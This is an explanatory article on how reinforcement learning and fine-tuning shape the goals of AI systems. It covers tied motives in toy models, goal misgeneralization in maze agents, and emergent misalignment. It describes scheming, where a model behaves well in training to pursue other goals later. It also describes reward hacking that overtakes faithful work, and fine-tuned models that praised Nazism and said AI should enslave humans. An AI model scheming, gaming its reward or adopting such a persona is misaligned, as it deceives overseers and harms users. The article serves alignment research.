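It is also impossible to recover the reward from behavior, even with perfect data. In the policy gradient rule, adding a constant to every reward leaves $r_i-\bar r$ unchanged, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the step size. Rewards of 5 and 7 therefore produce the same updates as rewards of 0 and 1 with a step twice as large. A system's choices also give no information about the rewards for situations that never came up.

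### A tie between two motives

In July 2026, Geodesic, an AI safety organization in Cambridge, England, published a toy model in which two motives earn the same reward. Geodesic studies how a language model's state before heavy reinforcement learning affects what it becomes afterward.

In a simple version, the system acts on one of three motives, picked at random. The *ineffective* motive always fails and earns 0. The *intended* and *rival* motives always succeed in training and earn 1, but they lead to different actions elsewhere. Each motive has a score $z$, and the scores set the probabilities $\pi_0$, $\pi_I$ and $\pi_R$ by the same formula as before. The average reward is $\pi_I+\pi_R=1-\pi_0$, so both successful motives beat the average by $\pi_0$. For very small steps, the update rule gives

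$$\dot z_I=\pi_I\pi_0,\qquad \dot z_R=\pi_R\pi_0,\qquad \dot z_0=-\pi_0(1-\pi_0)$$

where the dot means rate of change. The ratio $\pi_I/\pi_R$ equals $e^{z_I-z_R}$, so its logarithm changes at the rate

$$\dot z_I-\dot z_R=\pi_0(\pi_I-\pi_R)$$

This is positive whenever the intended motive is more likely than the other and the system still sometimes fails. Both motives have the same advantage over the average, but the system acts on the more likely one more often, so training reinforces it more often. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for any number of motives.

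Their proof also gives an easy way to work out the numbers. Both $e^{-z_I}$ and $e^{-z_R}$ fall at the rate $\pi_0/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the three values of $e^{z}$, so the difference between them never changes. The sum of the three scores never changes either, because their rates of change add up to zero.

Suppose the system starts at 90% ineffective, 6% intended and 4% rival, and let each score be the logarithm of its probability. Then $e^{-z_I}=1/0.06\approx16.67$ and $e^{-z_R}=1/0.04=25$, a difference of 8.33. The product of the three values of $e^z$ is $0.9\times0.06\times0.04=0.00216$. Writing $u$ for $e^{-z_I}$, the probabilities at any later time stand in the proportions

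$$\text{intended}:\text{rival}:\text{ineffective}\;=\;\frac1u:\frac{1}{u+8.33}:0.00216\,u(u+8.33)$$

As training goes on, $u$ falls. When it reaches about 0.75, the proportions are 1.34 to 0.11 to 0.015, and the system succeeds 99% of the time.

| Success rate | Intended | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 6% | 4% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 34.6% | 15.4% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 73.5% | 16.5% | 4.4 |
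| 99% | 91.5% | 7.5% | 12 |
| 99.9% | 97.2% | 2.7% | 36 |

A lead of two percentage points grows to 84. The rival motive also gains at first, because the system mostly fails and any motive that succeeds does better than average, but it later declines. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leading motive eventually takes over completely, but in this model it does. The ineffective score falls without limit, so the conserved sum forces $u$ toward zero, while $e^{-z_R}$ can't fall below 8.33.

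Swapping the 6 and the 4 also swaps every number in the table, so the system ends up 91.5% rival. But the reward curve is the same at every step. A developer watching it would see success climb from 10% to 99% in both runs, and could tell them apart only by testing situations where the two motives would lead to different actions.

The plain gradient turns a small lead into near-total control, but two other training rules would preserve the starting ratio. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that a *natural gradient*, which rescales each update to cancel the effect of how often the system acts on a motive, would keep the ratio at 1.5. A system that succeeds 99% of the time would then act on the intended motive 59% of the time and on the rival 40%. Many developers also penalize a model for drifting from where it started. The best policy under the usual penalty multiplies each starting probability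 by a factor that depends only on reward, so motives that earn the same reward would again end at their original ratio.

### Small batches and unequal rewards

Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, so chance also matters. Suppose each update uses eight samples from the 90/6/4 start. The chance that all eight fail, leaving the model unchanged, is 43%. In about a third of batches with at least one success, the rival motive appears more often than the intended one.

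Suppose a batch contains seven failures and one success, and the success came from the rival motive. The average reward is 1/8, so the rival's score rises by $\tfrac18\times\tfrac78\approx0.11$ times the step size, and the intended motive's score doesn't change. With a large step size of 4, this single batch puts the rival ahead, at 8.8% to 8.5%, and later updates tend to widen its lead. With small steps and large batches, these chance differences mostly cancel out. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with the two motives exactly level still drifted apart, and they drifted further when batches were small and steps were large.

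A different problem arises when the rival earns more. Geodesic's example is a system that can complete 80% of its tasks faithfully but also has a hack that always works, so faithful attempts earn 0.8 on average and hacking earns 1. Suppose it starts at 90% failure, 9% faithful and 1% hacking, and takes steps of size 1 along the exact gradient. It is 80% faithful after about 13 steps. Hacking shrinks to about 0.3%, and the faithful share stays above 99% for well over a thousand steps. But hacking becomes as common as faithful behavior at around step 1,800, and by about step 1,930 the system hacks 98% of the time.

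The reversal comes from the advantage term. Once the system rarely fails, faithful attempts earn almost exactly the average reward, so training barely reinforces them. The hack still earns 0.2 more than the average whenever the system tries it.

Starting with hacking at 0.1% and faithful work at 9.9% delays the takeover roughly 160-fold, to about 290,000 steps, which may well be longer than the training run. But the reward still favors the hack, and training with small batches may reach it early by chance. Geodesic found that some runs did so even from starting points that looked safe under the exact gradient.

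This difference matters to a designer who hopes to attach a goal by preparing the model before training. When the two motives earn the same reward, the designer can favor honesty without giving up any reward, so training doesn't counteract the preparation. Center on Long-Term Risk emphasizes this freedom, but also warns that teaching a model to describe itself as well-meaning may change only what it says about its motives. When the rival motive earns more, the effect of preparation can at best last until training ends, and the designer would do better to correct the reward.

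### A test with language models

Barzdukas and colleagues built the same situation into real language models. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on a mixture of answers from two invented characters to multiple-choice science questions. Each question was labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, and Bob did the reverse. Both characters gave their name at the start of each response. After this training, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

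The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the name. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, about what the original Gemma scored, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The A and B questions differed only in their label, so the model had not lost any knowledge it needed. Training on B questions had the opposite effect. In a much larger Gemma model, with 27 billion weights, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on A questions and fell from 44% to zero on B questions.

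The names were not essential. In another version, one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, and the reward again depended only on the answer. After training on B questions, which the Chinese reasoner answered, the model also reasoned in Chinese on 95% of A questions, up from 40%. Its accuracy on A questions dropped from 55% to 11%.

These experiments show that reward can select a whole pattern of behavior, including parts that were never scored. But most of them don't test characters that earn the same reward, because Alice earns more than Bob on A questions. An experiment with year labels comes closest. The fine-tuning data contained three characters, who answered questions labeled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the data, respectively. The researchers then trained the model on questions labeled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 characters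 both answer these, so they earn the same reward.

The 2025 character rose to 81%, and its lead over the 2026 character grew from 3 to 1 in the fine-tuning data to at least 4.3 to 1. The toy model also predicts a growing lead, but it would have reached almost 40 to 1 by the time success reached 99%. One comparison isn't enough to determine how strongly real models amplify a lead. When the researchers next trained on 2026 questions, the 2026 character rose to 96%, since only that character now earned reward.

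Barzdukas and colleagues call their models deliberately artificial. They put each character in by hand and used a consistent name or language to unify it. We can't tell from this experiment whether honesty and flattery exist as such separate bundles in an ordinary pretrained model.

### Counting the rivals

People can easily invent rivals to any intended concept, and some conclude that training will probably produce one of them instead. Carlsmith set out the best-known version of this argument in a 2023 report on *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. A model that earns high reward because it has good intentions needs fairly specific goals, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well during training. So there are "more" schemers that earn high reward, and other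 things being equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope reply in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. A function that fits those 992 can give any answers to the rest, so nearly all such functions are useless for addition, but the network still learned to add.

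Training can also produce bad networks. Tom Goldstein and colleagues made some by rewarding a network for failing on a separate set of examples. These networks had near-perfect training scores but did little better than a coin flip on new data. Many had weights close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. So ordinary training clearly does not choose evenly among the networks that fit the data.

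Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favor any. Its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. In the paradox, we draw a random line across a circle and work out how likely it is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside. The chance is 1/3 if we pick the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint, so the question has no single answer until we specify how to pick the line. The post still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers train these systems.

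Evan Hubinger corrected the count in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, arguing that we should count the ways of writing a program, not the functions it could compute. If a network has room for $N$ bits and a rule takes $k$ bits to specify, the remaining $N-k$ bits can be anything, so there are $2^{N-k}$ ways to store the rule. Simple rules can therefore be stored in far more ways than complicated ones, and the count correctly predicts that networks learn addition instead of memorizing.

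Another commenter asked why counting rivals matters if simplicity decides everything. The number of rivals matters because many complex rivals can together outweigh a simpler concept. Suppose pointing to the intended concept takes 20 bits and pointing to each rival takes 30. The intended concept outweighs any one rival by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to 1, but 5,000 such rivals together outweigh it by almost 5 to 1. Nobody knows how many rivals there are or how many bits each takes, and the argument can't be used without those numbers. Carlsmith finds talk of simplicity in these debates "often problematically vague".

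Another reason for caution is that, even in this toy model, the update rule decides whether the number of rivals matters. Suppose the system initially succeeds 10% of the time, with 4% coming from the intended motive and 0.1% from each of sixty rivals. Under the plain gradient, by the time the system succeeds 99% of the time, the intended motive accounts for 93% and the rivals together for 6%. The intended motive comes out ahead because it started with a bigger share than each rival, even though the rivals had more combined. Under the natural gradient, the rivals would keep their combined 3-to-2 lead.

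Belrose and Pope also doubt that there is any inner goal for training to get right or wrong. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Where the dots are nearly always flies, natural selection doesn't favor one target over the other. They answer that the frog has no precise inner goal, and that training only needs to produce the right behavior in the situations a system is likely to meet. But the problem remains even without inner goals, because a frog in a laboratory full of black pellets still either snaps at them or doesn't, and a model still either praises the broken function or points out the bug.

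The addition example is also weaker than it looks as evidence about concepts that tie in training. The network's new problems were the same sort as its training problems, whereas rival concepts agree on that sort of problem and differ on others. Belrose and Pope do cite evidence that good training performance usually predicts good performance on test sets that look fairly different. That is encouraging, but it doesn't justify their conclusion that the chance of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their essay refutes the claim that an unintended result is likely because most rivals are unintended, without showing which of the tied concepts training would favor.

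### What the model leaves out

The toy model gives each motive a separate score and fixed behavior. In a real network, motives share weights, so strengthening one can strengthen or weaken another. Training also improves the skills that serve a motive. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a related toy model, pointed out that some motives may win because their skills improve faster, even if they earn less at first. For example, a system that reasons explicitly about its reward might find good strategies sooner than one that doesn't. *Physics of RL* also adds varied tasks, and an initially rare motive can win if it is useful in all of them.

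Two motives may also rarely earn exactly the same reward. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive might earn slightly less than a faithful one in training, because a schemer sometimes reveals itself. If so, the faithful motive could gain strength even if it started out much weaker. With imperfect raters, the rival motive might earn more instead.

A small starting share isn't always a serious handicap, either. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly amplified correct moves that the model already preferred, but on hard ones it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent. It could overcome a poor start because correct moves earned more reward than wrong ones. It can't do that when two motives earn the same reward.

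The starting split is the hardest input to supply. The toy model sets it at 6% and 4%, but a developer would have to measure how often a pretrained model acts from honesty and how often from a wish to please, in situations where both lead to the same answer.

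## Maze agents and which feature of an object becomes the goal

Small game-playing agents are easier to study than language models because researchers can train hundreds of them, move the reward somewhere new, and watch where the agents go.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right, then tested it with the coin elsewhere. The agent still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training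 rewarded.

The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so training could have attached the goal to either "the coin" or "the right-hand end". When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough to produce an agent that collected coins anywhere.

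The original agent's goal is harder to identify, because an agent that only runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. Even that small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent could also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. The agent has two parts, one that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that it could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept running right and passed through it all 114 times. The same rewards had tied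 the critic's estimates to the end wall and the agent's actions to moving right, and had tied neither to the coin.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues analyzed the internals of one of these networks, which had 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

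In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, three distances predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for walking distance, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby draws the mouse toward it. Shard theory would predict this kind of influence.

Even in training, going to the corner was never as good as going to the cheese, because the cheese could be anywhere in the 5×5 area. But the goal of reaching the corner brought the mouse close to the cheese, and the goal of reaching the cheese took it the rest of the way. Someone looking only at the high reward could easily miss that two goals were producing it.

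A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that works like a coarse map of the maze. In 11 of them, activity was high wherever the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. When they raised one of the layer's 32,768 values, in one channel, the mouse often went to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the cheese.

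This only partly passes the alteration test. The edit was less effective at steering the mouse to spots far from its usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

The channels may also hold information about where the cheese is without being what makes the mouse seek it. If so, editing them can send the mouse to a new place but can't give it a goal other than cheese, just as telling a hungry person that a restaurant has moved changes where they walk but not how hungry they are.

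### Brown and Young's colored shapes

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compares more kinds of training than these studies did, to find out how an agent's whole training history affects its goals. The agents receive images of randomly generated 8×8 mazes, each containing a goal object with a color (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. It trains for three million steps on one kind of object, such as a red cross, and in some cases for three million more on a second kind.

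The first stage produced 12 agents, one for each possible goal object. Brown and Young then retrained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents. The main analysis uses all 108 agents. For their prediction method, they added 190 agents whose training mazes could also contain a worthless distractor, for a total of 298.

The researchers tested every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The test objects also included a color (green) and two shapes (circle and hollow diamond) that had never belonged to a goal. There were 24 objects in total, which gave 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

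Nothing in training had taught the agents how to choose between two goal objects, so they might have wandered or chosen inconsistently. To check, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which ranks chess players, to score every object for each agent. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the object pairs and used them to predict the agents' choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score in 89.7% of these held-out pairs. These agents therefore have fairly stable preferences, even among unfamiliar objects.

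Shape usually influenced those preferences more than color did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. The agent trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses, but the agent trained on red diamonds was an exception and mainly pursued red things. The reward had favored color and shape equally in both cases, so the preference depended on how *salient* each feature was, meaning how readily this type of network learns to rely on it.

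Early preferences also persisted through later training. One agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had brought any reward in the second stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited its preference for the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did, even though crosses are normally the most salient feature. Its preference for red was already enough to lead it to the new goal. For the same reason, some agents' rewards didn't dip when the goal changed.

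### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's prediction method replaces an agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each color and shape. An object's value $V$ is the value of its color plus the value of its shape. When a maze contains objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted chance of reaching $a$ first is

$$\frac{e^{V_a}}{e^{V_a}+e^{V_b}+1}$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

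The method then simulates policy gradient training on these few numbers. The simulated reward includes a bonus for unpredictability, which keeps the values from growing forever. Training stops changing them once the goal object's value reaches a fixed target $T$. If all features are equally salient and the goal starts with value $V$, each of its two features gains

$$\Delta v=\frac{T-V}{2}$$

Brown and Young describe this as a *projection*: the values move by the shortest route to a point where the goal is worth $T$.

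Suppose $T$ is 4 and every feature starts at zero. Training on a red cross gives 2 to red and 2 to cross. If the agent then trains on a black cross, that object is already worth 2 because of its shape. That is 2 short of $T$, so black and cross gain 1 each.

| Training history | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross | 0 | 2 | 2 |
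| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The second row shows all three effects. Red keeps its value, cross gains value, and black ends up with half the value it would have had from training on a black cross alone. The ring shape adds no value for this agent, so a red ring is worth 2 and a black ring 1. If the agent is offered both, the formula predicts that it will reach the red ring first 67% of the time and the black ring first 24% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only black objects.

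Reversing the two stages swaps the values of red and black. But if the goals share no feature, such as a red cross and a black ring, all four features end with a value of 2 in either order. This matches the experiments, where the order of the stages had strong effects only when the goals shared a feature.

The fear predictor in the spider example stopped learning in the same way. Psychologists call a related effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that already expects a shock after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. Brown and Young point out that their method closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of such conditioning.

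Real features differ in salience, so the full method also estimates how strongly each one responds to training and how much the agents confuse one feature with another. Using these estimates, and again starting from zero with a target of 4, training on a red cross gives a value of about 2.7 to cross and 1.3 to red, while training on a black cross gives about 3.5 to cross and 0.5 to black. The estimates also imply that training on diamonds makes an agent value circles, presumably because the two look similar at this low resolution.

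Leaving out near-ties, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases, or 79% when Brown and Young ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. By their main measure of error, the method covers 79% of the distance between random guessing and the best possible set of scores for each agent. A version that looks only at the last training stage covers 59%, so earlier training matters. A version that includes both stages but ignores their order covers 78%, so overall, the order of the goals matters far less than which goals an agent has trained on.

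The order made more difference in a harder test, where Brown and Young fitted the method only to single-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage ones. The method's error was 0.185, compared with 0.202 for the version that ignores order and 0.378 for random guessing. This accuracy is good evidence that the method captures something about how the preferences form, because it had never been fitted to an agent with two goals.

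The rule also suggests how a designer could choose between features that always appear together. Suppose the final task has to use black crosses, but the designer wants the agent to care about crosses, not black. Training on red crosses first would leave cross at 3 and black at 1, instead of 2 each, but the agent would also keep some preference for red. The designer also has to know which features the network uses, and these may not be the ones a person would name.

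### Agents that prefer color

Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite preference, for color over shape, in another maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They first noticed that shrinking the game's images for the network made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They fixed this and simplified the mazes, but most agents still strongly preferred the gem.

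The way computers store color offers a better explanation. An image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line with the red channel, the green channel or both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. Given a green line and a yellow gem, many chose the line and others chose the gem. An agent that relies on the red channel can hardly detect a green line, so it goes for the gem. One that relies on the green channel can detect both objects and tends to choose the line.

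Much of what looked like a choice between color and shape was therefore an arbitrary choice between channels. In a regression, agents' preferences between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line. Chance also produced some very unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

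Brown and Young's red and blue objects each use a single channel, so their agents did not face this ambiguity. But Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and argue that having many similar training histories partly makes up for this. That seems reasonable for averages, such as the greater pull of shapes, but less so for individual cases like the red-diamond agent, which might have turned out differently with another seed.

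### Goals that form in stages

An agent's goal can also change while its task stays the same. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a mouse to find cheese on an open grid. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The mouse typically went through three phases:

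1. It moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

Elliott and colleagues had predicted this kind of progression from a theory of an idealized learner, which trades performance against complexity. Let $G$ be a policy's *regret*, the gap between the reward it earns and the most it could earn. Let $\lambda$ be a measure of its complexity, and $n$ the amount of experience so far. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner favors the policy with the lowest

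$$F=nG+\lambda\log n$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that heading for the corner has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 10, while heading for the cheese has no regret and a complexity of 50. The learner then favors the corner until $n$ reaches about 3,200, and the cheese after that. The networks in the experiment were trained by policy gradient and so differ from this idealized learner, but their estimated complexity also jumped whenever regret fell sharply.

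So an agent can pursue the wrong goal for a while because that goal is simpler, even when the right one earns more reward. More training fixes the problem here because the corner-seeking mouse keeps missing cheese. If the cheese had always been in the corner, as in the CoinRun setup, heading there would have had no regret, and training would not have pushed the mouse into the third phase.

A later paper from the same group, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), measures how the complexity of each part of such an agent's network would respond if one starting position became slightly more common in training. During the first phase, while the mouse was still ignoring the cheese, this measure picked out a small set of positions in which the cheese was right beside the top-left corner and the mouse was along one of the two walls that meet there.

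There are at most 22 such positions, out of thousands. When Elliott and colleagues removed them from training, the share of runs that reached the third phase fell from 91.4% to 67%. Removing the mirror-image positions at the opposite corner lowered it only to 89%. A few well-chosen situations can therefore strongly affect which goal an agent ends up with, as the 2% of moved coins did in CoinRun. These situations showed up in the internal measurements before they showed up in the mouse's behavior.

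Agents that behave alike can also differ inside. Elliott and colleagues trained 101 mice with the cheese placed uniformly at random from the start, so its placement favored no direction. Early in the third phase, 80 of the networks nevertheless handled one or two of the four compass directions differently from the others, and which ones depended mostly on the starting weights. Turning the mouse away from the cheese in those directions took a stronger change to the network's activity, a difference that watching the mouse find the cheese would not have revealed.

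It is less clear whether the corner-seeking phase has a lasting influence. At the end of training, the networks of mice that had skipped it differed from the others, but most of this difference disappeared when Elliott and colleagues compared networks that had spent equally long in the third phase. They also expected that, if the phase had a lasting influence, directions that corner-seeking already handled well would be especially hard to disrupt in mice that had gone through it. The effect was instead stronger in mice that had skipped it, and Elliott and colleagues have no explanation for this.

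In Brown and Young's experiment, by contrast, early preferences clearly lasted. One likely reason is that the agents lost no reward by keeping them. An agent that still liked blue diamonds did just as well in a maze whose only object was a red cross, whereas a mouse that still liked the corner missed cheese. Brown and Young's equations are consistent with this explanation. Without distractors, a stage of training directly changes only the values of the goal's own features and any that the agent confuses with them. If the maze also contains a tempting distractor, training lowers the value of the distractor's features. A designer who wants to remove an old goal may therefore need to include situations where pursuing it reduces reward.

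### From mazes to pretrained networks

All these agents are tiny by modern standards. Brown and Young used one network design, one reinforcement learning algorithm, one kind of task and at most two stages. The preference for shapes probably comes from their type of image network, since earlier research found the same bias. Their method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. This works for colored shapes but may not for a concept like honesty, where the same blunt remark can be good or bad depending on who asked for it.

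The first stage also started from random weights, so the agents learned to recognize red crosses and to pursue them at the same time. By the second stage, a network had a concept of red, but it also had a preference for red. The persistence of that preference therefore isn't evidence that the second stage attached a goal to the concept, because the first stage alone had produced it. Blocking is more relevant because the earlier training changed which feature the later training attached the goal to.

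A pretrained language model differs from the maze agents because most of its concepts have never been associated with reward. If blocking works the same way in language models, a model that already tends to please people might learn little about honesty from training in which the honest answer is always the pleasing one. Running the prior-learning test on language models would check this.

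## Narrow fine-tuning that makes a language model broadly harmful

Unlike the maze agents, a language model has concepts of many kinds of character, including malicious ones, before developers reward it for anything. Since 2025, researchers have found that a small amount of fine-tuning on one topic can make the concept of a malicious character influence the model's answers on many other topics.

### Insecure code and a malicious character

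Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 answers to coding requests. Each answer was insecure code with no comment or warning. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazi ideology and said that AI should enslave humans.

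The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. On eight selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

All 6,000 training answers fit both "write insecure code" and "act like a malicious character", so training could have taught GPT-4o either concept. The two concepts lead to different answers on questions about other topics, and there GPT-4o answered as a malicious character would a fifth of the time. Harmful answers became more common when the question asked for a reply formatted as Python code, which made the question look more like the training data.

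In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. This model did not become broadly harmful. A helpful person would write insecure code for such a class, so the answers were no longer a sign of malice. The researchers suspect that the assistant's apparent intent causes the broad harmfulness.

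The malicious character seems to come from pretraining. Betley and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had no earlier fine-tuning. This model answered everything with code, so they placed their questions inside a programming task. It gave harmful answers even more often than the ordinary assistant version, though this comparison is rough. One reply was a line of code that displayed "join my cult", which counts as both insecure code and a harmful answer.

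Rewarding a model can produce this effect, just as training it to imitate examples can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers on a single topic, such as health or car maintenance. The model then gave harmful answers on other topics too. Because a reward is only a number and doesn't describe a character, this suggests the model already had a suitable one. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes named the character it was playing, such as a "bad boy persona".

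### Why the narrow rule loses

Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why the models became broadly harmful when they could have learned to give bad answers on only one topic. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones.

They first tried to keep the damage narrow by mixing in good advice on other topics. The harm still spread when only a sixth of the examples were bad. It stopped spreading when only a twelfth were bad, but at that level the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

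So they added a penalty to the loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)+\beta\,D(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual loss for imitating the bad medical advice. $D$ measures how far the model's word probabilities on non-medical questions have moved from the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the weight on $D$. With a large enough $\beta$, training produced a model that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no harmful answers to the general questions. The network can therefore learn to give bad advice only on medical questions, but ordinary training doesn't produce that behavior.

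With a smaller $\beta$, some models looked narrow because they gave no harmful answers to general questions, but harmful answers appeared when the researchers scaled up what the models had learned. Training had taught these models the general solution, and the penalty had kept it too weak to show in their answers to general questions.

Soligo and colleagues then compared truly narrow solutions with general ones. They did this for three kinds of trained change: a single vector added to one layer's activity, and a smaller and a larger *adapter*, which is a set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. They ran three tests:

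- **Efficiency.** They scaled each learned change up and down and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, and typically needed a smaller change to do it.
- **Stability.** They mixed random noise $y$ into the learned change $x$, using $x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$. At every noise level $\varepsilon$, the narrow solution's loss rose more.
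- **Removing the penalty.** They started from the narrow solution and continued training with $\beta=0$. The model went back to giving harmful answers on general topics, even though all its training data were medical.

The general solution also moved the model's word probabilities about twice as far from the original model's, on both medical and general questions. A small change in the weights can have such a large effect if it acts on something the network already uses. These results support the previously theoretical claim that reusing an existing concept is the easier solution to learn, although the concept reused here was unwanted.

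A model that misbehaves everywhere is better at imitating bad medical advice than one that misbehaves only on medical questions. One proposed explanation is that the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and incurs a large loss when it fails. The imitation loss for each word is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that word, so it becomes very large when $p$ is close to zero.

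Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general model always gives the right word a probability of 0.6. Its loss is 0.51. The narrow model gives it 0.7 on 95% of questions, but on the other 5% it fails to recognize the question as medical and gives only 0.001. Its average probability is higher, at about 0.67, but its loss is also higher:

$$-0.95\ln 0.7-0.05\ln 0.001\approx 0.68$$

A skeptic replied that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. But uncertainty raises the loss even when the model makes no outright mistakes. For example, a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental. A model that is 95% sure it should give bad advice puts about 5% of the probability on other answers, which adds about 0.05 to the loss. A model that gives bad advice on every question avoids this added loss. If this explanation is right,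 narrow models should be less confident in their bad advice when a question looks less medical.

Another reader found the result unsurprising because adding a penalty to a loss usually makes a model worse at the original task. That is a fair point about the comparison of losses, but when the researchers removed the penalty, training could have improved the medical answers while keeping the rest of the model's behavior intact, and it didn't.

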